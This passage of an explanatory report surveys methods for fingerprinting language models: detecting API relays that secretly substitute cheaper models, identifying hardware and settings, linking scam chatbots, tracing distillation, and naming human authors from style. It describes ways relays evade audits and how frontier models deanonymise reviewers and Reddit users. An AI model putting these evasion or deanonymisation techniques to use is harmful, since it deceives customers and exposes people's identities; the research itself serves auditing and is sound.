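One of the four exceptions was almost certainly a substitution. An endpoint advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The billing also matched Gemma 4. Models divide text into tokens differently, and the endpoint billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving the official Maverick but did not explain the counts,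 and within a week OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. Another exception was probably the advertised model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the other two.

A relay may substitute another model on only some requests, which makes the cheating harder to detect. The test by Miao and colleagues is designed to estimate how many. It asks each of five questions 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the relay and the official service had the same distribution of answers. The researchers average tan[π(½ − *p*)] over the five questions and convert the average, *T*, back into a single *p*-value, ½ − arctan(*T*)/π. This gives great weight to a very small *p*-value. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give an uninformative 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005, so a relay that disguises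 itself on four questions can still fail because of the fifth.

To estimate the share of substituted requests, the test finds the mixture of two known models that best fits the relay's answers. In the coin example, if the advertised model answers "heads" 90% of the time, the substitute 50% and the relay 80%, the best estimate is that the relay substitutes a quarter of the requests, because ¾ × 90% + ¼ × 50% = 80%. In simulations where half the requests were substituted, the typical error of the estimate was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question, and below two points with 500.

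These simulations used stored answers from known models, and Miao and colleagues have not yet tried the estimate on live relays. They also assumed that the relay sends the same share of every kind of request to a substitute model. A relay that sends suspected test questions to the real model would appear to use the substitute less often than it does.

On real answers, the basic test for substitution was correct in more than 99.5% of decisions for the four models that the researchers studied most closely. But each average covered fifteen dishonest cases and one honest one, so a false-positive rate of 5% would lower it by only about 0.3 points. False alarms become much more common when a relay serves the right model with different settings. For example, a request for answers in a particular style or format made the test reject the genuine DeepSeek model in at least 99% of trials. A rejection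 shows that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but the customer still has to find out why.

Wang and colleagues developed AgentProv partly because providers often add a system prompt, standing instructions that the customer may not see, which can change a model's wording without changing which tool it would use. A typical test asks the model to send an email and offers it Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo tools in random order, with descriptions of similar length. The full test has 20 such tasks, each repeated 50 times. It compares how often each tool is chosen at the two endpoints, then shuffles the endpoint labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

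AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and did not wrongly reject any model when comparing it with itself. In a further test, with system prompts added to five small models, AgentProv wrongly rejected one of 15 cases (7%), while Model Equality Testing, an older method that compares the text of answers, wrongly rejected ten. The difference between the methods is large, but with only 15 cases, AgentProv's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

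Its main weakness is that a relay could pass by sending only some requests to the real model, and still save a good deal of money by sending the rest to a cheaper one. The test no longer detected GPT-4o-mini posing as GPT-4o once the real model answered half of the requests, or GPT-5.4-mini posing as GPT-5.4 once the real model answered 40%.

All of these methods depend on questions that the relay does not recognise. Bruckner expects that testers can reword their questions, but has not checked whether the answers stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger model's choices of tool, and it passed on the tasks it was trained on but failed on new ones. Testers therefore have good reason to keep some questions secret. They may also need to test long conversations to catch the mid-conversation switches that Tian studied.

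### Asking a model its name

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is called. The endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. But a relay can easily prevent this by adding "You are Llama 4 Maverick" to the system prompt. Hidden additions to prompts are common. OpenRouter billed 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, and the excess was the same for every message Parikh sent.

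A model can also get its own name wrong without any interference, because it learns the name in training, and text written by another model may teach it that model's name. Even a correct name is often too vague to identify the model. At one of Parikh's two unresolved endpoints, the replies named Mistral as the developer, but Mistral made both the advertised model and the newer model that the endpoint resembled. At the other, the replies named DeepSeek, while the model's written reasoning included the sentence "You are a large language model, trained by Google". Parikh gives that sentence little weight because models often invent instructions they were never given.

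A model's habits are harder to change with a prompt. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to pretend to be GPT-4o and showed it examples of GPT-4o's choices, but AgentProv still detected the substitution.

### Identifying settings, software and hardware

A customer or regulator may need to know a model's settings as well as which model it is, because the same weights can behave quite differently with another system prompt or a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) try to recognise an instance, meaning a model together with its exact settings. A regulator who has tested one instance for safety could then check whether a company is still running it.

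FLIPS prompts a model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts it to zeros and ones. It calculates 57 statistics on the sequence, many of them from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. Most models produce poor random sequences because at most steps they strongly favour one of the two words. Which word they favour depends on the weights, the settings and the sequence so far, so changing any of these can alter the pattern.

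The researchers tested 237 instances of 25 models. With 32 requests, FLIPS picked the right instance 77% of the time, while a version of LLMmap that they retrained for the task reached at most 33%. FLIPS almost never mistook one model for another, and most of its errors were between instances of the same model with different system prompts or levels of quantisation.

The method in *FLIPS* was much worse at detecting new instances. When 10% of the instances were new, it flagged 41% of the new ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. This matters to a regulator, who mainly wants to know when a company has changed something. The full paper reports accuracies of 77% with known instances and 66% with some unknown ones. The conference abstract gives 96% and 90%, but the full paper's figures are safer to use because detailed results support them.

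The computer that runs a model also leaves traces in its answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations slightly affects the result, and different chips and programs use different orders. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.99999994 and its H100 returns 0.99999905. These differences add up over the billions of operations behind each token. When the researchers asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the probability of "Yes" ranged from 38% to 56% depending on the system. At temperature zero, where the model always gives the most likely answer, some systems would therefore answer "Yes" and others "No".

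The researchers collected thousands of questions that leave a model nearly undecided or strain a particular part of the system. They used these questions to identify the inference engine (the program that runs the model), the attention backend (which performs one of the model's main calculations) and the type of chip. At temperature zero, they identified all three perfectly with as few as 113 questions. At higher temperatures, chance hides much of the signal.

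| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperatures 0.3 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 76–80% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 46–71% |
| Chip | 33% | 100% | 58–78% |

A customer could use this method to check that a host is using the chips it advertises. An attacker could use it to find out whether a service runs an engine with a known security flaw. Both would need to know the model already and build reference systems for comparison. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this impractical for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run their models on private software. The three models tested were also small, with at most about seven billion weights.

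### Linking scam chatbots

An investigator who receives two scam messages may want to know whether the same chatbot wrote both. The investigator may have no reference to compare them with, because nobody outside the operation has seen the system prompt. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) therefore train a model to read two conversations together and score how likely they are to involve the same chatbot. This is linking, although the researchers call it fingerprinting.

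Their "detective", a small language model, holds an ordinary conversation with the suspect and steers it towards a chosen topic. It avoids strange questions that might alert a human operator. For training, the researchers had the detective talk to chatbots built from six models and 40 system prompts, on 70 topics. They then tested the method on system prompts not used in training. With one conversation from each chatbot, the AUC was 0.77, which is too low to support a conclusion about any particular pair. With 50 conversations from each, it rose to 0.94.

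The researchers also used real conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. They removed repeated scripts and changed personal names so that the method could not rely on them, and it reached an AUC of 0.87. In this test, two conversations counted as "the same" if one account had held both. The researchers did not know which system prompts the scammers used, or whether two accounts belonged to one gang. The method can therefore recognise an account's habits in real scams, but the test did not measure how well it connects different accounts that share a prompt, which is what investigators of scam networks most need it to do.

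### Was this model derived from mine?

A developer may suspect that a competitor has copied its model, changed it a little and released it under a new name. To check, the developer needs a test that still identifies the model after small changes, unlike a customer verifying that they received the advertised model, who needs a test that detects such changes.

Some people edit a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, a procedure known as abliteration. LLMmap usually identifies the edited model as the original. That answer would please the original's developer, since the copy does descend from its model, but it would badly mislead a regulator who had approved the original.

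As part of a survey of fingerprinting for copyright audits, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built LeaFBench, a benchmark for the developer's question of whether one model derives from another. It contains 149 versions of well-known models, made with 13 kinds of modification. Some modifications change the weights, such as quantisation and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Others keep the weights the same and change the setup around the model, for example by adding a system prompt or a system that looks up documents. A good test of derivation should trace all these versions to their parent model, including ones that FLIPS would try to tell apart.

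Similar answers are only moderate evidence that one model was built from another. The company Writer presents Palmyra X5 as a model of its own and does not disclose whether it started from another developer's. Bruckner found that the fingerprints of Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, an open model, were as close as those from two halves of one model's answers typically are. Parikh asked different questions and found the same pairing, with each model the other's nearest neighbour. Two independent tests make coincidence unlikely, but as Parikh points out, they do not prove that Writer built on Qwen. Two models may also answer alike because their developers used similar training data, or because both learned from the outputs of a third model.

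A lack of resemblance doesn't prove that two models are unrelated either. Nvidia states that one of its Nemotron models is derived from Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Heavy further training had apparently erased the Llama family's characteristic behaviour.

A model's tool choices can indicate which model's answers it was trained on rather than which model it was built from. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1. In the AgentProv tests, these models resembled one another whichever model they had started from. The Hermes models, which another developer had fine-tuned from Llama and Mistral, stayed closer to their original models than to each other. A developer who finds that another model's tool choices match those of its own may therefore have found either a copy of its weights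 or a model trained on its answers, and would need other evidence, such as a comparison of the weights, to tell which.

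## Recognising a model from its ordinary writing

Active probes need access to the model. An investigator who has only text, such as a suspicious essay or a batch of scam emails, has to use passive fingerprinting, which looks for a model's habits in text it wrote for some other purpose.

### How a text classifier works

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Researchers give the same prompts to several known models and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They train the classifier on most of the answers and test it on answers to different prompts, so it cannot succeed by memorising topics.

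The simplest classifiers count patterns. Tian built one that uses up to 30,000 words and pairs of words, 50,000 runs of two to four characters, and 43 measures of style, such as length and punctuation. Words and runs that appear in almost every text get less weight than rare ones. During training, the classifier learns how strongly each pattern points towards or away from each model. It then adds up the evidence in a new text to give each model *k* a score *z*ₖ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

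P(model *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If three models score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier may be confident about one of the three even when a fourth model wrote the text.

A neural classifier learns during training which patterns to use. Tian started with a Llama model that other researchers had adapted to convert a passage into a list of numbers, then trained it further, together with a final layer that turns those numbers into a score for each source. The classifier can use word order and patterns that nobody thought to count. It is hard to tell afterwards which habits it relied on, but it is more accurate than the pattern counter. When both were set to wrongly flag about 5% of Claude Sonnet's own replies as not Sonnet's, the neural classifier correctly flagged 87% of Haiku's replies, compared with 51%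 for the pattern counter.

Much of what identifies a model is its vocabulary and layout. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises earlier work on telling five chat systems apart, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. A neural classifier was right 97.1% of the time, and a classifier using only word counts was right 85.5% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words of each text, and 73.1% when they kept only the markdown, the symbols that mark headings, lists and bold type.

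A classifier may do worse on subjects and model versions missing from its training data. To address this, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, developed a method that learns how each family of models writes, then picks the family most likely to produce the text. When both the subject area and the model version were new, it was right 74% of the time, nine percentage points better than the best alternative.

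### What survives editing

People often edit a model's text before anyone else sees it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested which of a model's writing habits survive editing. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different model family. They stripped surface features from the answers by cutting up to 15 words from each end and removing formatting, capitals and punctuation. Separately, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each answer in full. The table shows the share of answers that a classifier traced to the right model. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

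| Evidence used | Original | Surface stripped | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout and punctuation | 52% | 26% | 48% | 23% |
| Vocabulary range and grammar | 61% | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| Words and runs of characters | 80% | 68% | 68% | 54% |
| Embeddings | 66% | 51% | 58% | 42% |
| All combined | 81% | 67% | 72% | 56% |

Layout is the easiest habit to remove, while much of a model's word choice survives even a full paraphrase by another model. An accuracy of 56% after paraphrasing is too low to identify the source with confidence, but it is far above chance, so paraphrasing does not reliably hide the source.

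The classifier was less accurate on short texts. After both kinds of editing, it was right about 22% of the time when given 50 words from the beginning or middle of an answer, and 27% when given the last 50.

The task affects accuracy even more than the length does. On unedited answers to prompts it had not trained on, the classifier was right for 95% of arguments and advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations, but only 36% of rewrites of a supplied passage and 39% of answers that combined several sources. The last two tasks fix most of the content in advance, which leaves less room for a model's own habits. The fingerprint is therefore likely to be much weaker in an email that a person wrote and a model polished.

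Fingerprints also transfer poorly between languages. A classifier trained on English answers identified 39% of Chinese answers and 35% of Persian ones.

Modarres and colleagues then had the classifier choose between two closely related models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from the later Llama 4 Maverick 72% of the time, but from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 61%.

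For a finer test, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and learns a compact update Δ*W* to add to them. They could then set the strength of the change, *α*, anywhere from 0 to 1:

*W* = *W*₀ + *α*Δ*W*.

The adapted model became easier to tell from the original as *α* increased. But each Llama version was almost indistinguishable from the one before it. A developer who changes a model in small steps could therefore escape notice at each step, even if the total change is easy to detect. All of these tests gave the classifier a fixed list of candidates that included the true source, and investigators often lack such a list.

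### Asking a frontier model whether AI wrote a text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the newest general-purpose models are as good as specialised detectors at detecting AI-written text. In May 2026 critics mocked the literary magazine Granta for simply asking Claude when it was accused of publishing a story written by AI. The accusation did not stand, and the story went on to win the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

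The researchers use a plain prompt. They give the model one text, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The model must list the features it noticed, quote an example of each, and state what each one suggests and how strongly, before it weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. It has no special training for the task and relies on what it learned about AI writing from its ordinary training data.

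Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also detected 97% and flagged none of the human documents. One error is too few to estimate Gemini's false-positive rate precisely, but the rate for documents like these is probably below 0.06%.

Other documents may be harder to classify. The researchers counted only English texts and left out any whose human authorship they doubted. They also tested the models on 812 news articles from November 2026 that Pangram had classified as human-written. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of these, about 50 times its earlier rate, and other frontier models flagged up to 5%. Nobody could check who wrote the articles, so some of the flagged ones may have been AI-written.

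Mixed authorship causes more misses. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the text, Gemini 4 Carbon detected the model's part in 81% of cases. Some of these edits were very light, changing a median of 2% of the words, and missing them would rarely matter.

Models have quickly become good at this. On a smaller sample that included such mixed cases, GPT-4o from 2024 judged 55% of the texts correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, judged 94% correctly.

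### Naming the laboratory

Desai and colleagues used almost the same prompt to ask which model wrote a text as they used to name human authors, who are far more numerous than models. They had 34 models from 11 laboratories write 2,542 short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five frontier models which model wrote each one.

| Detector | Right laboratory: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right laboratory: eight other laboratories' texts | Right model: all texts |
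|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable's 99.8% is remarkable for a task with no list of candidates, but it is a detection rate, not the chance that an answer is right. Fable attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, although Anthropic's models had written only 299 (51%) of them. It was right 39% of the time when it named OpenAI and 79% of the time when it named one of the eight other laboratories. These figures depend on the mix of texts. The eight laboratories supplied 21 of the 34 models, and an answer of "Anthropic" would be more reliable where most AI writing comes from the three largest developers.

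Even Fable could rarely name the exact model. It did so for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead. Little of a new model's writing has had time to enter another model's training data, so this method is least useful for the models investigators are most likely to encounter.

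The detectors' explanations largely agree on how each of the big three laboratories' models write.

| Models | Content and tone | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence, likes aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last "and" in a list |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Treats opposing views charitably, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
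| Gemini (Google) | Piles up adjectives and clichés, invents named sources and quotations | Mixes curly and straight quotation marks |

Many people write this way too, and no single trait identifies a model. Fable attributed one story to Google because the story ended in a run of very short sentences and also mixed two kinds of apostrophe. According to Fable's explanation, the short sentences alone could have fitted several models.

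The reasons a model gives may also not be the ones that decided its answer. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human-written because it contained a date earlier than the first language models. But when the researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, its verdicts changed no more often than when they ran the same prompt twice. The table is therefore a guide to what detectors notice, and it would be risky to accuse anyone based on one entry.

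### Inherited style and distillation

A model can acquire its style from another model. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. Fable traced 93% of K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot, but none of K3's. Fable, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu.

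Distillation would explain this, because a model trained on Claude's answers learns their wording along with their content. The dates are also consistent with distillation. Anthropic reported that Moonshot ran a distillation campaign against Claude between May and July, and that Zhipu ran one in June and July, shortly before it released GLM-5.3 in August. In their September advisory, the US agencies also named K3 as a model trained on Claude's outputs.

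But the detectors may have guessed a laboratory they knew. Fable's training data ends in June 2026, so it had probably never seen K3's writing. Desai and colleagues believe that such guesses account for most of the texts by open models that detectors attributed to Claude, because the detectors' explanations mention few of Claude's distinctive traits. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted the same dry wit in these two models' texts as in Claude's, and far less of it in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models.

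The researchers also checked the resemblance without asking a language model. They used Burrows' Delta, a measure that scholars devised to settle disputes about authorship. It compares how often two writers use each of *n* features, in this case the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting:

Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)|.

Here *z*ᵢ is how many standard deviations a writer's use of feature *i* is above or below the average. If one model uses semicolons one standard deviation more than average and another uses them half a standard deviation less, semicolons add 1.5 to the sum.

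Two halves of the same model's texts were about 0.2 apart. K3 and GLM-5.3 were between 0.21 and 0.24 from the nearest Claude model, almost as close as a model is to itself. Earlier models from these laboratories were at least 0.27 from any model of the big three. The distances are based on word counts, with no default guess that could favour one laboratory, so the resemblance is real.

Models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, provide further evidence against the fallback explanation. Burrows' Delta placed MiniMax's M2.5, from February, closest to a Claude model, and on news and opinion pieces it placed M3, from June, closest to a GPT model. The detectors' answers also changed, from mostly Claude for M2.5 to nearly always GPT for M3. We would not expect that change if the detectors were merely naming a familiar laboratory.

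A real resemblance can still have other causes. Recent models from several laboratories have converged on a dense style that packs much information into few words. When Desai and colleagues removed the effect of six measures of density, K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in all three kinds of text, but K3's shift towards Claude shrank by about half and GLM-5.3's by 29%. A model might also pick up Claude's style from the public web, where, by one estimate, AI wrote nearly a third of the better-quality text in August 2026. That would more likely produce a gradual change, though, than the sudden one between K2.6 and K3.

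Distillation is therefore the most likely explanation for K3 and GLM-5.3, mainly because the style evidence agrees with independent reports. Style alone would be a poor test for distillation. Anthropic reported that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 to 3.7, but Fable still attributed 89% of texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. Alibaba may have copied skills, such as coding, that have little effect on prose style.

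Other researchers have built tools to pick a distilled model's "teacher" from a list of candidates. Ko and colleagues' method found the right teacher for every distilled model they tried. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents a method that compares recurring sentence structures. It picked the right teacher for every descendant of DeepSeek's R1 that the researchers tested, even after other groups had trained these models further. In both studies the researchers already knew the teacher, so the results give little evidence of how often such a tool would wrongly flag a developer who had distilled nothing.

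Teacher models sometimes have habits of phrasing or formatting that are easy to spot. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 answers examined, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of them. A developer can suppress such habits by changing the prompts used to collect the answers, so their absence doesn't rule out a particular teacher.

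A student model still differs from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues could tell the two apart 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and almost always for a Mistral pair.

### Contagious fingerprints

Style can also pass between models within a single conversation. For example, when a relay swaps one model for another, the substitute can pick up the style of the model it replaces. Tian calls such a fingerprint "contagious".

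A relay has a strong reason to switch models partway through a conversation. Because each request includes all the earlier messages, later turns cost much more than early ones. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens. A relay that used the promised model for the first four turns and then switched to a cheaper one would cut its costs by 52% to 61%.

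Tian tested this with conversations that began with real users' requests and then followed a script, so that every model received the same user messages. The table shows the share of the substitute model's replies that the neural classifier flagged as not coming from the advertised model.

| Advertised model and substitute | Substitute's own conversation | After the switch | After the switch, classifier retrained |
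|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, replaced by DeepSeek | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet, replaced by Haiku | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet, replaced by MiniMax | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, replaced by DeepSeek | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, replaced by GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The loss was large for Sonnet and small for Sol. Retraining the classifier on conversations with a switch helped when they included the substitute model, but it did not help with MiniMax, which was not in the training data. A tester would therefore have to guess in advance which model a dishonest relay would substitute.

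Tian measured the effect in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the advertised model. Inheriting a conversation raised the substitute's log-odds by 6.5 on average, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into about 40%.

Further experiments kept the user's latest message the same and changed only the conversation before it. When another model restated the earlier replies in its own words, between 2.7 and 4.3 of the 6.5 points disappeared, depending on which model did the rewriting. When Tian had the replies rewritten in a third model's style, the substitute began to resemble that model. The content stayed roughly the same, so the substitute must have been imitating style. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation, so it was not copying phrases. The effect was still present six turns after the switch.

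Active probes avoid this problem but can wrongly flag the genuine model. Questions such as "pick a random number" exposed every substitute, even after a switch, but a long conversation changes the genuine model's answers too. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma 3 27B returned 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A test calibrated on fresh conversations therefore flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation, and the genuine Sonnet in 28%. Probes are also easy to spot. A simple classifier recognised 98% of them while mistaking 1% of ordinary requests for probes.

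### The LINEUP test

Both failures come from a reference that ignores the conversation so far. Tian's test, called LINEUP, takes its references from the same conversation as the reply:

1. The tester has an ordinary conversation through the relay and chooses a reply to audit.
2. The tester sends the same conversation, up to that reply, to the official model *m* times and collects *m* reference replies.
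3. A classifier scores the audited reply and the references for their resemblance to the advertised model.
4. The tester ranks the audited reply among the references and converts the rank into a number *u* between 0 and 1.
5. The tester repeats this for several turns and combines the results.

The rank formula is

*u* = [*a* + *V*(*b* + 1)] / (*m* + 1),

where *a* is the number of references that score lower than the audited reply, *b* is the number that tie with it, and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay is honest, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A small *u* means that the reply resembles the advertised model less than that model's own replies do.

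Suppose that the tester collects four references and the audited reply scores lower than all of them. Then *a* and *b* are both 0, and if *V* happens to be 0.5, *u* is 0.5/5, or 0.1. An honest relay would produce a value this low one time in ten, so a single turn proves little. Now suppose that *u* is 0.1 on four turns in a row. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives

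−2 Σ ln *u* = −2 × 4 × ln 0.1 ≈ 18.4.

For an honest relay, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom, two per turn, and exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. The statistic here is 18.4, so the tester rejects the relay's claim. Values of 0.5 on all four turns would give only 5.5, well below the cut-off.

LINEUP needs several turns because a reply can do no worse than come last. With four references, even a substitute that came last every time would have a *u* of 0.05 or less on only a quarter of turns. In Tian's trials, LINEUP detected 25% of substitutes from a single turn, while a classifier with a fixed threshold detected 55%. After four turns, LINEUP was slightly ahead, at 82% against 77%.

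That comparison favoured the fixed threshold, because Tian had calibrated it on recent, honest conversations of exactly the right kind. Few customers have such data, and LINEUP's main advantage is that it does not need them. LINEUP also works better with a weak classifier. When the pattern counter replaced the neural encoder, LINEUP detected 75% of substitutes after four turns, while the fixed threshold detected 55%.

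LINEUP's detection rate varied widely between models. It detected the substitution in 97% of conversations when GPT-6 Luna was substituted for GPT-6.1 Sol, but in only 57% when MiniMax was substituted for Sol. LINEUP is also weaker when a relay substitutes only some replies. In tests on open models, it detected 78% to 79% of relays that replaced half of the replies at random, and about 35% of those that replaced a quarter, even after eight turns.

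A relay cannot recognise the audit, because it sees only ordinary conversation. It could still try to avoid detection by generating eight replies from the substitute and sending the one most like the advertised model's. This lowered detection from 90% to 78% on open models and multiplied the relay's output costs by eight. It works only if the relay knows how the tester scores replies, so Tian advises keeping the scoring method private.

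The tester needs access to the official model, with the same settings as the relay. An audit of four turns takes 16 extra requests, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The tester should also collect the references at the same time as the replies. In an early trial Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test wrongly rejected three of 24 honest conversations, perhaps because the official service had changed in the meantime.

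## Identifying a person from writing style and tone

Scholars measured writing style to settle questions of authorship long before language models existed. Typically, they knew that one of a few people had written a text, and they had plenty of other writing by each candidate. The most useful features were often ones that writers barely notice, such as function words ("the", "of", "but"), which sentences need whatever their subject. A columnist who moves from football to tax law changes most of her nouns but may keep using "which" and "however" at much the same rate.

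Researchers usually test these methods on collections with a lot of text from each author. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including one with 100 news stories by each of 50 authors and another with 1,000 film reviews by each of 62. Investigators tend to have less text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that forensic cases often involve several possible authors and little reference material.

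Some researchers use language models within this older procedure. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a method in which a model is given measurements of features such as average word length in two articles and asked how likely it is that one person wrote both. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract with a list of five candidate authors, because models without a list often named people outside the dataset or gave incomplete answers.

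### Naming an author with no list

Desai and colleagues gave models no list and asked them who wrote a text. The prompt was almost the same as in their tests on AI writing, so the models again had only the text and what they had learned in training.

Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The reviews and their authorship had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. A team member who had helped to run the conference ran the test himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, or 50% if abbreviated first names and missing middle names count as errors. Opus 5.5 named 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

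Giving the model a closed list of candidates still improves its accuracy. When the researchers gave Fable the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, it correctly attributed 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews, up from 55% without the list. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and Fable correctly attributed about nine in ten of the reviews written by people on the list.

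ICML reviewers are easier to recognise than most people because they belong to a small field and publish a lot. The researchers also tried other kinds of text, all of which appeared online after Fable's training cutoff, except for reviews that six researchers contributed privately.

| Text | Number | Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | 398 | 56% |
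| Papers on language technology (any co-author) | 120 | 46% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31% |
| Signed peer reviews from other fields | 1,559 | 21% |

On Reddit, Fable's success depended heavily on how much a person had posted. It identified the user behind 2% of comments when that user had no activity in the same forum over a recent 12-month period, 13% when they had 1 to 50 posts and comments, and 69% when they had more than 500. Its success rate also varied by forum, from 13% in one about anthropology to 79% in one about the programming language C++. Active users wrote more of the comments, which raised the overall figure, but Fable identified only 26% of users at least once. Reddit usernames are pseudonyms, so a correct answer links a comment to an account but doesn't show who owns the account.

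### Familiarity, effort and confidence

A model can often predict whose writing it will recognise. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name or username and asked how well it knew them, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5's ratings predicted which Reddit accounts it could identify with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount each account had posted. Writers can use such a rating to judge their own exposure, but an investigator can use it only if they already have a name to ask about.

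Letting the model reason for longer helps most with people it knows slightly. The table shows Fable's accuracy on Reddit comments.

| Fable's familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

The size of that gain is uncertain because only 19 accounts were slightly familiar to Fable, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts. Similarly, when models answer factual questions, reasoning helps them recall rare facts more than common ones.

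Fable's stated confidence is more useful to an investigator because it comes with the answer. On the public texts, Fable stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were correct. This group accounted for about four-fifths of all its correct answers. Only about 7% of the less confident answers were correct. Fable named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers.

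The 25% threshold works much less well for other models. Above it, Argon and Sol were right about half the time and DeepSeek only 7% of the time, compared with 87% for Fable. Fable's figure would probably be lower if most of the texts came from people unfamiliar to it.

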